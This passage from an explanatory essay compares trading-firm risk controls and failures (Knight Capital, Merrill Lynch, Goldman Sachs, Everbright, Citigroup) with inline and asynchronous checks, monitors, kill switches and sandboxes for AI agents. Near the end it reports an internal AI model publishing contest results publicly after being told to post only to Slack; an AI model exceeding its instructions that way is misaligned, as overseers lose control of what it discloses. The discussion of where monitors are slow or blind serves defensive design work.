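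Taken at face value, these figures are a twentieth of the SEC's lowest estimate and less than a hundredth of its highest. The comparison is rough because the SEC estimated the total delay to an order that had previously gone straight to the exchange. That delay may include the detour through the broker's computers, while a seller may time only the check. None of the firms published its method. Distance also matters at this scale, because light in an optical fibre travels only about two kilometres in ten microseconds.

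### What fits into a few microseconds

Each of these checks is designed to catch a simple mistake, and each misses mistakes that another would catch. The SEC describes a client who wants to buy 2,000 shares at $2.00 but enters an order for two shares at $2,000. A limit on value would miss the error because both orders are worth $4,000, and a limit on size would miss it because the order is for only two shares. A check against the market price would catch it because the client is offering a thousand times too much per share.

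The price check misses an order for 200,000 shares from someone who meant to buy 2,000 if the price is right, but a size limit can catch it. If a program sends the correct order a hundred times, each copy may pass both checks, so the broker also needs a check for duplicates. The duplicate check is harder to set because identical orders are sometimes intentional, as several firms told the SEC. The SEC allows brokers to be more tolerant with a high-frequency trader than with a private investor.

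A message-rate limit counts orders over a short period and refuses any beyond a set number. It can stop a runaway program whose orders vary enough to pass the duplicate check, but it does nothing about a disastrous order sent on its own. A similar limit could stop an agent that deletes hundreds of files a second, even if each deletion looks reasonable by itself.

These checks are fast because people do the slow part in advance. To choose a credit limit, a broker reviews the client's finances and trading habits. The SEC estimated that an average broker would need about ten hours of staff time to set its credit and capital limits. When an order arrives, the computer only has to add its value to a running total and compare the result with a stored number. Developers of AI agents can make some decisions in advance too, for example by listing the databases an agent may change. They can't do this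 for questions that arise only during the conversation, such as whether "clean up old branches" includes those on the remote server.

Firms can save more time by running the checks in hardware. A field-programmable gate array, or FPGA, is a chip whose circuits a firm can configure for a particular task. An ordinary processor works through a program's instructions, while an FPGA can use separate circuits to compare an order's price, size and value at the same time. According to Markets Media, another trade publication, FPGAs add almost no latency when they run the checks that Rule 15c3-5 requires. The article also raises the concern that firms under pressure to be fast will keep their checks as simple as possible, and that such checks may not be effective.

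Simple checks do not work well for options, which give their owner the right to buy or sell something at a fixed price and can double or halve in value within a normal day. Fortis Clearing argued that any single price limit wide enough to suit all options would be meaningless. The risk of a new option trade also depends on what else the client holds, because one position may cancel out another. Calculating this risk before each order could take so long that the client would miss the trade. Fortis therefore thought that monitoring after the trade, with enough collateral from the client, could prevent defaults as well as checks beforehand.

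The SEC still required automated checks before every order, including orders for options, but it left the details to each broker. A broker could set a rough limit on the value of a client's option orders and calculate the full risk after the trades. The rough limit would block some safe orders and allow some risky ones, but it would cap the damage a client could do before the full calculation finished. Collateral alone would do this only if the client had put up enough.

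Keeping a running total was apparently harder than comparing an order with a fixed limit. Three industry groups asked for more time, particularly to build the credit and capital limits (SEC, 2011). The SEC kept the July 14, 2011, deadline for most of the rule but gave brokers until November 30 for these limits.

### Why surveillance runs afterwards

No single order shows that a trader is manipulating the market. In one form of manipulation, marking the close, a trader buys or sells near the end of the day to move the closing price, but another trader might send the same order for an honest reason. To tell them apart, an investigator has to look at what each trader did before and after the order, and what each stood to gain. Some of the evidence doesn't exist when the order arrives. For example, if a trader places large orders to mislead others and then cancels them, the cancellations are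 part of the evidence.

The SEC therefore requires surveillance staff to receive trade reports immediately, but lets them finish their analysis later. The broker can also use the reports to see how much money is at risk at that moment. Fortis Clearing remarked that receiving a report is very different from knowing what to do with it. An asynchronous check on an AI system has the same weakness if its alarms go to somebody who doesn't understand them or has no authority to stop the system.

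Late surveillance is more acceptable for market manipulation than for runaway orders. A manipulator can harm other traders before anyone notices, but the broker knows who its client is, and authorities can impose a fine or a ban months later. The threat of punishment deters people who expect to be caught, but it does little to stop a malfunctioning program.

Some manipulation is simple enough to block in time. In a wash trade, the same person is both buyer and seller, which makes a share look more actively traded than it is. Fortis Clearing wanted exchanges to stop these trades automatically, since an exchange can compare the two sides just before it matches them. The exchange needs a reliable way to tell that both orders come from the same person, but it doesn't have to judge intent.

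### The European rules

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2016), often known as RTS 6, requires investment firms that trade by algorithm to combine fast and slow checks. It is based on the principle that different risks need different controls, so firms must check orders before sending them, watch their trading in real time, and control their market and credit risk after the trade. The UK kept the regulation in its own law after leaving the EU.

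The pre-trade checks resemble those in the United States. FIX Trading Community's *ValueCheckTypeCodeSet*, part of a standard format for trading messages, describes two of them. Price collars block or cancel orders priced outside a set range, and a maximum order value blocks unusually large ones. The regulation also requires limits on the number of shares in an order and on the number of messages. Under a further check, the system switches off a trading strategy after a set number of repetitions, until a designated member of staff turns it on again. This check is useful because it has a person look before the program continues, without first having to detect an error.

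The regulation requires real-time monitoring alerts to appear within five seconds of the event, and the firm must then act as soon as possible. The algorithm in the SEC's example would have sent orders worth $30 million in those five seconds, and $390 million if somebody took another minute to stop it. Real-time alerts can catch a problem that passes the pre-trade limits, but they can't replace those limits.

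The European Commission requires each firm to have "kill functionality", the ability to immediately cancel any or all of its unexecuted orders on every exchange it uses. Cancelling these orders doesn't reverse completed trades, just as stopping an agent doesn't restore the files it has already deleted. Firms also have to test whether they can reach staff with enough authority outside trading hours.

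The same regulation allows five seconds for alerts about disorderly trading but much longer for alerts about manipulation. The firm's automated surveillance system must produce manipulation alerts by the start of the next trading day, or by the end of that day if people do part of the work.

Each year, firms must also test their systems at twice their peak message and trading volumes from the last six months. This is a sensible test for any monitor whose checks can queue. In the simple queue model, a check that was busy 45% of the time at that peak would be busy 90% of the time in the test, and the average time to a verdict would be five and a half times as long.

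### Limits, kill switches and halts at the exchange

Several firms told the SEC that exchanges should do more of the checking. Fortis Clearing argued that if the exchange checks every order in the same way, all traders face the same delay and no broker can attract clients by checking less. Brokers also don't each have to build the same software. Lime Brokerage agreed that the exchange is the best place for price checks but noted that an exchange can't see what a client is doing elsewhere. An exchange might therefore pass an order that takes the client far over its total credit limit.

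The SEC kept the main responsibility for these checks with brokers. They may use an exchange's tools if they control the settings, and exchanges may add their own checks. The EU made checks by exchanges compulsory in a companion regulation, RTS 7. The text published by Better Regulation requires trading venues to limit the number of orders each member sends per second, run pre-trade controls and have ways to manage sudden price moves. NEX SEF (2025), a venue that follows the UK version, describes limits on the price, volume and value of orders and on the number of messages. *RTS 7* (2015), a draft of the regulation, gave venues five seconds for real-time alerts, the same limit that firms have.

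An exchange must also be able to suspend a trader and cancel a member's waiting orders. A member can ask the exchange to cancel its orders if a technical fault keeps it from doing so itself. A kill switch outside the failing system still works when that system no longer responds to commands. For an AI agent, the equivalent would be a cloud host that can revoke the agent's access token even if the program running the agent has crashed.

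Trading halts are the last layer. They react to prices, so they can limit the effect of an error that every earlier check has missed. After a sudden market crash on May 6, 2010, the SEC published a plan to pause trading in certain shares for five minutes if their price fell 10% within five minutes. The SEC reported that in June and September 2010, order-entry errors moved the share prices of the Washington Post Company and Progress Energy so severely that trading paused.

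A pause of this kind begins only after the price has moved, so some people have already traded at a bad price. Since 2013, US exchanges have used price bands, which prevent those trades. For most large companies, the band normally extends 5% above and below the average price of the previous five minutes. If the average is $100, shares can't trade below $95 or above $105. If the market stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes so people can work out whether the price is an error or reflects real news. A separate rule stops trading in all shares, usually for 15 minutes, if the S&P 500 falls 7% from the previous day's close.

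A price band is an inline check, while a halt is closer to an asynchronous one. Both also affect traders who have done nothing wrong, which is why exchanges set them wide enough to act rarely. The checks at each layer see different things:

| Layer | What it can see | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|
| Trading firm | Its own strategy and positions | A strategy that repeats itself or behaves oddly |
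| Broker | The client's orders through that broker, on every exchange | Orders over the client's credit limit |
| Exchange | Orders from all members, on that exchange only | Extreme prices, too many messages, a member that can't stop its own system |
| Halt across the market | Prices, but not the reason for a fall | All trading |

The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US futures markets, also relies mainly on exchanges. In December 2020 it adopted three principles that require exchanges to have rules to prevent, detect and limit disruptions from electronic trading, to put every electronic order through their own pre-trade checks, and to tell the CFTC promptly about significant disruptions. The principles don't list specific checks or set time limits. The CFTC had withdrawn a much more detailed proposal earlier that year. Broad principles are easier to keep up to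 date as technology changes, but they make it harder for an outsider to tell whether an exchange has done enough. Europe's five-second limit is easy to verify, but a firm can meet it with an alert that nobody acts on.

### What firms actually checked

In 2010 the SEC believed that most brokers already had some pre-trade checks, although the range of checks varied from firm to firm. Staff at the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago interviewed trading firms, brokers and exchanges, and reported in 2012 that runaway algorithms were more common than they had expected. About two thirds of the proprietary trading firms, which trade with their own money, had experienced at least one, and so had every exchange they interviewed.

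Most of the trading firms that built their own systems applied fewer pre-trade checks to some strategies, which they said was to reduce delay. Fast strategies can do damage most quickly, so firms were saving time where a missing check could cost them most. Many firms had not adopted all the industry's recommended controls, and some relied on another firm further along the order's path to catch a runaway algorithm. These findings come from a small number of interviews in which firms described their own practices, so they don't give reliable percentages for the whole industry. Firms also had reason to make their controls sound better than they were.

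Several layers of risk checks can lose most of their benefit if each layer relies on the others. Suppose a trading firm, its broker and the exchange each catch 90% of runaway algorithms, and their misses are independent. Only one in a thousand would get past all three. If each loosens its checks because it expects the others to catch the problem, and so catches only 50%, one in eight would get through.

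## Knight Capital and other trading failures

On August 1, 2012, a software error cost the US broker Knight Capital more than $460 million in about 45 minutes. Knight handled roughly a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, and it had risk checks at several points in its systems. The fullest public account is the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a settlement in which Knight neither admitted nor denied the findings.

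### How a customer's order turned into thousands of trades

Knight's router, called SMARS, divided large orders into smaller ones. A customer's order to buy 1,000 shares (the parent order) might become ten child orders for 100 shares each, sent to different exchanges. The router had to stop sending child orders once it had bought 1,000 shares.

An old function in the router, Power Peg, counted the shares already bought to determine when to stop. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the counting step to an earlier point in the program and didn't test Power Peg again. If anything switched Power Peg on after that, it would keep sending child orders for a completed parent order.

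In July 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for small investors, due to start on August 1. The new code reused a flag (a yes-or-no setting on an order) that had once switched on Power Peg. This was safe only if the new code replaced the old on all eight of the router's servers. Knight installed it in stages from July 27, but a technician missed one server and nobody noticed. Knight had no written procedure requiring a second person to check the work.

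The first sign of trouble came at 8:01 a.m. on August 1, 89 minutes before the market opened. After some orders for early trading reached the router, an internal system began e-mailing a group of staff with messages that named SMARS and gave the error "Power Peg disabled". It sent 97 before the opening. Knight hadn't designed them as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived.

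After the opening, seven servers handled the new orders correctly, but on the eighth the flag started Power Peg. The server sent child orders in rapid succession, however many shares it had already traded. In total, 212 parent orders went through the faulty code, and they led to more than 4 million executions, or completed trades, in 154 stocks. That is about 19,000 executions for each parent order. (The press release from the SEC (2013) gives 4 million as the number of orders, but the settlement uses it for executions.)

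Knight's technology staff looked for the cause while the router kept trading. In one attempt to fix the problem, they undid the latest change, often a sensible first response to a software fault, by removing the new code from the seven servers where it was working. This made the problem worse because it let the flag start Power Peg on those servers too.

By the time the orders stopped, Knight had mistakenly bought $3.5 billion of shares in 80 companies. It also had a $3.15 billion short position in 74 other companies, meaning it had sold shares it didn't own and would have to buy them back. In 37 of the stocks, the price moved by more than 10% while Knight accounted for over half the trading, so its own orders probably worsened the prices it got. The loss left Knight with less capital than regulators require, and in July 2013 its parent company merged with GETCO, another trading firm. Knight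 also paid a $12 million penalty in the first case the SEC brought under its 2010 market access rule.

### Why none of Knight's checks stopped the orders

Three systems checked orders before they reached the router. The 212 parent orders were small and genuine, so there was no reason to block them. The error arose afterwards, inside the router, and Knight had no adequate check between the router and the exchanges. Similarly, a check on an AI agent's prompt cannot catch an error that the agent makes after receiving it.

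The SEC pointed out that Knight could have compared the orders leaving the router with those entering it. If a customer wants 1,000 shares and the router has already bought 1,000, any further child order must be a mistake. The comparison takes one subtraction. Another part of Knight's order system recorded that the parent orders were complete, but Knight didn't pass this information on to the router.

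Knight also limited the price of a parent order and its child orders to within 9.5% of the best market price when the parent order arrived. The router could send any number of orders within that range. The limit also didn't apply to orders that arrived before the market opened and were meant for the exchange's opening auction, including the 212 parent orders.

The third check was a position limit on an internal account, the 33 Account. It held, among other things, shares from executions that Knight's systems couldn't match to an unfilled parent order, so the mistaken trades ended up there. The limit was $2 million, but exceeding it triggered no automatic action. One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when they exceeded their profit-and-loss limits, but Knight had no firm-wide limit that could block orders.

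Knight's position monitor, PMON, displayed positions after the trades. It sent no alerts and didn't show the limits, so anyone watching it had to know them already. It also fell behind when volume was high, as it was that morning, and then gave inaccurate figures.

Senior staff at Knight saw a large position building up in the 33 Account when the market opened, but they couldn't quickly tell where it came from because the account collected positions from several sources. Knight also had no procedure for responding to such an incident or deciding when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Detecting the fault therefore took about 45 minutes, even though staff had seen the position growing near the start.

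Knight had reviewed its controls before the market access rule took effect in 2011. The reviewers mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router malfunctioned. That October, one of Knight's desks generated price quotes from test data left over from a weekend disaster drill and lost nearly $7.5 million. Knight changed that system and added an item to a checklist, but it didn't ask whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

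### How fast an automatic stop had to be

Adding the purchases and the short sales gives a gross position of $6.65 billion. Knight built it up in about 2,700 seconds, at an average of roughly $2.5 million a second. At that rate, the 33 Account passed its $2 million limit after 0.8 seconds. The table shows what Knight would have been left with if an automatic stop had acted after various delays:

| Time until the stop | Gross position | Loss in proportion |
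|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $2.5 million | $0.2 million |
| 10 seconds | $25 million | $1.7 million |
| 1 minute | $148 million | $10 million |
| 5 minutes | $739 million | $51 million |
| 45 minutes (what happened) | $6.65 billion | $460 million |

These figures assume that the position grew evenly and that Knight always lost about 7% of it. Both assumptions probably make the early figures too high, because only one server was faulty at first and a small position moves prices less than a large one. If that server traded at an eighth of the average rate, the account would have reached its limit after about six and a half seconds.

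The result also doesn't depend much on how Knight measured its position. The purchases and short sales partly cancel out if the whole market rises or falls, so a firm might count only the $350 million difference between them. A $2 million limit on this smaller figure would have triggered after about 15 seconds.

A stop at $2 million might have caused too many false alarms. The 33 Account had other uses, and the SEC didn't report how often the account exceeded its limit on ordinary days. The router carried about 1% of all trading in US-listed shares, so each false alarm would have interrupted many customers. But with a looser limit of $100 million, the stop would have come after about 41 seconds and the loss would have been around $7 million.

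An asynchronous check that could switch off the router without waiting for a person would have prevented most of this loss, so Knight didn't need a faster inline check. Knight was already adding up its positions after each trade, which delays no orders.

### Whether the pressure to be fast was the cause

Competition for speed might seem to explain Knight's failure, because SMARS was a high-speed router and other trading firms told the Chicago Fed's staff that they ran fewer checks on some strategies to reduce delay.

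Most of the safeguards Knight lacked would not have delayed any orders. A second technician could have checked the servers days before the opening, and staff had nearly an hour and a half to read the e-mails. Retesting Power Peg in 2005, writing an incident procedure and linking the account limit to an automatic stop would also have added no delay. The only missing check in the path of the orders was a comparison of the router's output with its input. It should have taken very little time, since Lime Brokerage advertised in 2010 that it could run a full set of checks in under 10 microseconds. The SEC didn't explain why Knight lacked this comparison, so concern about delay may have played a part.

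Pressure to launch quickly is a more plausible cause. The SEC approved the exchange's program on July 3, four weeks before it started. Knight may have begun work earlier, and the SEC didn't blame the schedule, but the technician made the mistake during a hurried installation.

Speed helps explain the size of the loss. The router completed about 1,500 trades a second, so even a team that found the fault in five minutes would have been left with roughly 440,000 unwanted trades.

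### Merrill Lynch's limits were too high to matter

Merrill Lynch, another large broker, did check orders before they reached the market. *Merrill Lynch Settles SEC Market Access Charges*, a summary on the legal blog SEC Actions, lists four checks, which covered the number of shares, the value, the price and duplicate orders. Each could block an order, but managers had set many of the limits so high that mistaken orders passed easily.

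The SEC's *Merrill Lynch Charged With Trading Controls Failures That Led to Mini-Flash Crashes* (2016) reports that Merrill Lynch set a limit of 5 million shares per order for one stock that traded about 79,000 shares a day. That limit equals about 63 days of normal trading. The SEC counted at least 15 occasions between late 2012 and mid-2014 when Merrill Lynch's orders disrupted the market.

In September 2012, a trader sent a customer's order for 200,000 shares of Tyco to the market all at once, although the customer had asked for it to be spread over the day. The price rose 4% in less than two seconds. In April 2013, Merrill Lynch used the wrong algorithm to sell 381,020 shares of Qualys, and the price fell by more than 99%, also in less than two seconds.

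Bats, NYSE and Nasdaq's *Six Exchanges Collectively Fine Merrill Lynch $3 Million* (2016) describes a third case. With less than a minute left in the trading day on May 17, 2013, a trader entered an order to sell 400,000 shares of the oil company Anadarko. The trader worried that part of the order was stuck and entered another for 150,000 shares, with an instruction to trade aggressively. The price fell from $90.24 to one cent in the last second. The exchanges later cancelled all trades at or below $87.56.

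A stop that took ten seconds would have prevented nearly all of Knight's losses. It would not have helped in these cases because the damage was done within two seconds, so only an inline check could have prevented it.

Choosing the right limit is hard. After the SEC's investigation began, Merrill Lynch cut some limits from 25 million shares to 50,000. A 50,000-share limit would have blocked all the orders described here, but it would also block large orders that customers intend. A limit based on a stock's usual trading volume is more precise, but it can still miss errors. The first Anadarko order was about 12% of the average daily volume, which makes the second about 4.5%, so a 10% limit would have stopped only the first. In the Tyco case, the number of shares was correct and only the timing was wrong, so catching the error would have required a stricter limit for orders that trade immediately.

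Merrill Lynch periodically reviewed its controls and correctly found that they worked as designed. A limit of 25 million shares, for example, would have stopped an order for 26 million. But in these reviews the firm didn't check whether the limits would catch a realistic mistake. It had plenty of evidence to check with, because between July 2011 and October 2014 it filed more than 200 requests with the exchanges under their rules on clearly erroneous trades. Running the orders behind those requests through the limits would have shown how many the limits let through.

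An AI monitor with its threshold set too high would look just as healthy on a dashboard, because it would respond quickly, raise no false alarms and never interrupt anyone.

### Goldman Sachs's staff lifted the blocks

On August 20, 2013, Goldman Sachs staff switched off a check that was working. The firm kept a list of options trades it was willing to make, which was supposed to stay inside its own system until a matching customer order arrived. SEC Actions' *SEC Sanctions Goldman Based on Market Access Rule* explains that a configuration error in a router sent these offers to the exchanges as real orders, each priced at $1. About 16,000 went out in less than an hour, before regular trading began.

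Goldman had circuit breakers that shut off outgoing messages when there were too many in a short time. An employee lifted several of these blocks, according to the SEC (2015). SEC Actions adds that staff did so repeatedly before the opening and for two minutes after it. Not all of the employees responsible had received or fully understood the firm's policy on lifting the blocks. The price check did not help either, because Goldman used much wider limits before the opening than during the day. Limits like the daytime ones would have stopped thousands of the orders.

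A slow check could still have worked here, because many of the orders sat at the exchanges until the market opened, and Goldman could cancel them before then. It had stopped creating new orders and begun cancelling the old ones before the opening, but it didn't finish in time, and about 1.5 million options contracts traded within minutes.

Goldman lost $38 million and could have lost $500 million if the exchanges had not cancelled many trades or adjusted their prices, according to The Star's *Goldman settles SEC charges over 2013 trading incident* (2015). The exchanges' rules on obvious errors, rather than Goldman's own controls, spared it more than 90% of the potential loss.

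The SEC also found that Goldman calculated its capital usage only once every 30 minutes and had no automatic mechanism to stop orders if the total was too high. This played no part in the incident, but at the average rate of Knight's error, a position could grow by $4.4 billion between calculations.

### Everbright's error took two seconds

Four days earlier, an error at the Chinese broker Everbright Securities had moved the whole Shanghai stock market. According to Peking University's Chinese-language article *光大乌龙指*, a trader wanted to resend some orders and asked a programmer how the "re-order" function worked. The programmer pressed the button to demonstrate. It should have bought 24 stocks, but a programming mistake made it buy 24 stock baskets worth about a billion yuan each.

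The system should have enforced the trader's limit of 80 million yuan, but a second bug let the orders through. Within two seconds, the program generated 26,082 orders worth 23.4 billion yuan, more than 290 times the limit. That was $3.8 billion at the exchange rate CNN (2013) used. Everbright completed trades worth 7.27 billion yuan.

Everbright needed to check the orders before they went out. If they left as fast as the program generated them, they passed the trader's limit after about seven milliseconds, far too quickly for an automatic stop like the one Knight needed. The Shanghai Stock Exchange's *SSE Q&A on “Incident of Everbright Securities” on August 16* describes orders arriving between 11:05 and 11:07, so some may have taken longer. But even if they were spread evenly over two minutes, a stop after ten seconds would have let through nearly 2 billion yuan of orders. A kill switch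 that cancels waiting orders would also have helped little, because the exchange automatically cancelled whatever part of each order didn't trade at once.

The title of Caixin's *The Day Everbright Had to Pull Power Plugs to Stop Erroneous Trading* (2013) suggests that Everbright lacked a proper way to stop its trading system.

Other controls didn't make up for the broken limit. The Chinese securities regulator said at a briefing that the trading desk had never been part of Everbright's internal risk control system (Chen, 2013, *Error costs Everbright millions*). The regulator also blamed insufficient testing. Everbright had started designing the software only in June and had used it for fewer than 15 trading days.

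The Shanghai Stock Exchange's main share index jumped 5.96% within about two minutes. The exchange's monitoring system issued dozens of alerts, and by 11:06 staff had traced the buying to Everbright. They called the firm a minute later, but the people they reached were either out of the office or didn't know what was going on. Everbright made no public announcement until 14:19.

The exchange had accepted the orders because each one had a permitted size and an acceptable price. The largest was for 996,900 shares. The exchange argued that a wrong price is fairly easy to spot, but a very large purchase may be intentional. Its monitoring system raised more than 100 alerts on an average day, and staff passed on nearly 1,000 a year for further investigation, perhaps 4% of the total. Since so few alerts led to further investigation, it would have been hard to justify halting a trader because of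 one.

The trades were not cancelled. On the same day, Everbright sold 1.85 billion yuan of shares through exchange-traded funds and used index futures to bet that the market would fall, according to a statement from the regulator quoted in WatersTechnology's *CSRC Widens Everbright Glitch Probe*. Cai (2013), in *Regulator sets final penalties for trading error by Everbright*, reported that the regulator later fined the firm 523 million yuan for insider trading and banned four managers for life.

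### Citigroup's trader could click through the warnings

By 2022, European brokers had worked under detailed rules on automated trading for several years. On May 2 of that year, a trader at Citigroup in London wanted to sell a basket of shares worth $58 million. The trader typed 58 million into the quantity field instead of the value field, which created a basket worth $444 billion.

The *Final Notice* (2024) from the FCA, one of the two UK regulators that fined Citigroup, describes what the trader saw. The screen normally showed the basket's value, but a price feed was down, so the software used a price of −1 and the screen showed −58,000,000. The trader expected that figure for a sale of $58 million. Other fields showed the right value, but the trader didn't look at them.

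At 08:56 a window appeared with 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. Some came from hard blocks, which a trader can't override, and the rest from soft blocks, which a trader can. The other regulator's report, the PRA's *Final Notice* (2024), gives the number of hard-block warnings as 65. The trader overrode all the soft blocks with a single click, without scrolling down. One of the soft-block warnings should have shown the total value of the basket, but because of the missing data it showed only a message that the system couldn't find the value. A last window gave the remaining total, about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK". Something similar probably happens with permission prompts in Claude Code, since users approve the great majority of them.

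The automatic checks did much better. The table follows the basket through them:

| Step | Orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Basket the trader entered | 349 | $444 billion |
| Stopped by hard blocks | 58 | $248 billion |
| Not accepted by the trading algorithm | 7 | $7 billion |
| Suspended after trading began | 242 | $163 billion |
| Still free to trade | 42 | $24.6 billion |
| Shares actually sold | – | $1.4 billion |

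The final figure is small mainly because the algorithm was meant to spread the sales over the whole day, which gave people time to notice the mistake. At 09:07 the trader saw the wrong position on a separate risk screen, and after several attempts cancelled the orders at 09:10:30. By then, Citigroup had been selling for nearly 14 minutes, at an average of about $1.7 million a second. At that rate, it sold about $350 million of shares between the trader's discovery and the cancellation. A European share index fell about 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

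An inline hard block on the total value of a basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since 2013, with the limit at $4 billion by 2022, but London had only a soft block. Citigroup added the hard block in London eleven days after the incident.

Another check was too loose. The algorithm suspended trading in a stock if its price moved too far from where it had been when the order arrived. Citigroup had raised this limit from 5% to 15% in March 2020, when markets were unusually volatile early in the pandemic, and didn't review it until after the incident. The 15% limit suspended only eight orders, and the FCA concluded that a 5% limit would have suspended more.

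Within six seconds, the system produced 284 alerts about unusually large orders, but nobody acted on them. The team that normally watched for them was on leave, and the desk covering for it didn't pass them on. Its staff were reading newswires and phoning other desks to find out why the market was falling. A second monitoring team used software that had filtered out 226 of the 234 alerts about suspended orders. The team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled everything. It got no answer and waited four hours to follow up.

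If those 284 alerts had automatically paused the basket, Citigroup would have sold around $10 million of shares, assuming it sold at the average pace. Like Knight, Citigroup had an asynchronous check that could detect the problem within seconds but not stop it.

Citigroup had received a warning about its handling of alerts. In May 2018 it lost $2.7 million after staff dealt with one rejected order but didn't notice a related one in time. The PRA found that the monitoring tool didn't rank alerts by size, so staff worked through them in sequence. Citigroup's own review recommended ranking them. The two regulators fined the firm a total of £61.6 million.

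### Tests that would have revealed the faults

Knight and Merrill Lynch both checked that their controls worked as designed. Such checks can't reveal that a control is missing or that its limit is useless. After the Knight case, SEC official Daniel Hawke recommended asking, for every component, what would happen if it malfunctioned and what would limit the harm.

A firm can test its checks by introducing a fault in a copy of its systems and following it through to a simulated exchange. The PRA criticised Citigroup for testing each system separately and never following an order through all of them. A developer can test an AI agent the same way, by having it issue a destructive command against a fake database and recording which check stops the command and how long that takes. If the check only raises an alarm, the test has to continue until somebody stops the agent.

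Some of these faults would have been hard to think of in advance. Someone at Knight would have had to remember that Power Peg was still there to test it in 2012. Other tests don't need that foresight because they only check whether a limit stops anything when a system exceeds it. Among the tests in the table for Knight, the SEC named the double-check of the servers, the use of the e-mails as alerts and the retest in 2005. Most of the other tests in the table follow from how each check failed.

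| Firm | What failed | Test beforehand |
|---|---|---|
| Knight | One server had the old code | Compare the code on all eight servers, and send each a test order with the new flag |
| Knight | Power Peg no longer knew when to stop | After the change in 2005, send it an order for 100 shares and see whether it stops at 100 |
| Knight | Nobody read the 97 e-mails | Cause the error on purpose and time how long it takes someone to respond |
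| Knight | Nothing checked the router's output | Make a test router send too many child orders and see whether anything blocks them |
| Knight | The $2 million limit stopped nothing | Push a test account over the limit and see whether orders stop |
| Knight | The position monitor lagged | Replay twice the peak volume and compare the displayed positions with the true ones |
| Knight | Staff removed good code while trading continued | Rehearse an unexplained fault and time how long staff take to disconnect the router |
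| Merrill Lynch | Limits were too high | Run past mistaken orders through the limits and count how many get through |
| Goldman Sachs | Staff lifted the circuit breakers | Trip a breaker in a drill and see whether staff find the cause before lifting it |
| Goldman Sachs | Price limits were too wide before the opening | Send $1 orders to a simulated exchange under the early-morning settings |
| Everbright | The trader's limit didn't work | Use every order function, including "re-order", to exceed the limit in a test system |
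| Everbright | The desk was outside the risk system | Compare the list of desks that can send orders with the list that the risk system covers |
| Citigroup | No hard block on the whole basket | Enter 58 million in the wrong field, with the price feed disconnected |
| Citigroup | A temporary price limit became permanent | Give every loosened limit an expiry date, and replay old errors before renewing it |
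| Citigroup | Nobody acted on the alerts | Send a huge test order while the usual team is away, and time how long it takes someone to cancel it |

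## Choosing which checks must block

Knight Capital needed an automatic stop, while Merrill Lynch needed inline checks with tighter limits. A single AI agent can need both, because it may edit a draft and then delete a database. The developer therefore has to decide where to put the check for each type of action.

### What to ask about each action

Whether a check must block depends first on whether anyone can undo the action, and how long they have to do it. It is easy to be too optimistic about this. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes an internal model that was competing in a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. OpenAI had told it to post its results only to Slack, but it also submitted them to the contest's public page. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method,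 and six later record entries cite it. Closing the submission would have helped just as little if the model had published customer data.

Some actions are easy to undo but make later checks useless in the meantime. Turning a log back on takes a moment, but an asynchronous monitor that relies on it will have missed whatever happened while the log was off. Auto mode, the setting in which a classifier approves Claude Code's commands, has default rules against disabling logs and against irreversible acts such as deleting cloud storage in bulk.

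The faster harm grows, the less time a late check has. If a company can bear a loss of $10,000 and a faulty agent costs it $50 a second, the company has 200 seconds to detect the fault and stop the agent. A monitor that needs 20 seconds is fast enough, but waiting ten minutes for a person to answer a page would exceed the limit. A late check on fast-growing harm therefore needs an automatic stop, which Knight lacked.

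The choice also depends on whether a single action reveals the harm. A payment to an unknown account may look wrong by itself, whereas the harm in a series of small changes may not show until the end. Financial regulators split their checks this way, with price and size limits before the order and surveillance for manipulation after the trade.

Then compare how much harm the available checks would prevent. Suppose the best check that fits the latency budget catches a share *r*₁ of harmful actions, a slower one catches *r*₂, and stopping the agent after the slower verdict still saves a share *s* of the loss:

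*share prevented by the inline check = r₁*

*share prevented by the late check = r₂ × s*

A fast inline check might catch 80% of harmful actions, and a slower check that runs afterwards might catch 95%. If a late stop saves 90% of the loss (*s* = 0.9), the late check prevents 85.5% of the harm and is the better choice. If a late stop saves only half the loss, the late check prevents 47.5% and the inline check is better. For a deletion that nobody can reverse, *s* is zero, so a late check prevents none of the harm. A developer can also run both checks.

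Finally, the choice should account for how much harm a false alarm does. An inline check that wrongly refuses one command may only make the agent retry once. An automatic stop suspends everything the agent was doing, so the same false positive rate does more damage, especially on a long run with nobody to restart it.

| What the developer finds | Placement | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The harm is complete at once, one action reveals it, and a fast check is accurate enough | Inline check | Deleting a live database |
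| The harm is complete at once, only a slow check is accurate enough, and the action can wait | Delayed release | Sending an email to every customer |
| The harm builds up, or people can reverse it for a limited time | Asynchronous check with an automatic stop | Placing many small orders that the seller will cancel on request |
| The harm is small or easy to reverse much later, or shows only across many sessions | Later audit | Editing documents that have a full version history |

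Many actions need more than one of these. A large payment might have to pass an immediate check against a fixed limit, wait an hour before the bank sends it, and appear in a monthly audit.

No check is good enough when an action does all its harm at once and can't wait, and the only accurate check is slow. The developer can instead take away the agent's ability to perform the action, for example by running the agent in a sandbox, an isolated computer with limited outside access. A sandbox also limits the damage when a monitor misses something. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an overview from November 2026, lists sandboxing separately from blocking safeguards and monitoring.

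### How auto mode sorts actions

Auto mode divides an agent's actions in much the same way. Anthropic lets tools that can't change anything, such as those that read files or search text, run without the classifier. The agent can also create and edit files inside the project folder without waiting, because version control keeps earlier versions and lets the user review the edits. Most other actions wait for the classifier's verdict, including shell commands, web requests, changes to files outside the project and launching subagents (other agents that do part of the work). Users can exempt narrow commands, such as running a code formatter.

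The agent can read files without waiting for a check, even files that contain passwords. To do harm with a password, it would have to take a further step, such as sending the password to a website, and that step does wait. Similarly, if the agent writes a harmful script, the classifier judges what the script would do before the command to run it can execute. Anthropic has thus put the inline check on the step where harm would begin and kept the delay out of routine work.

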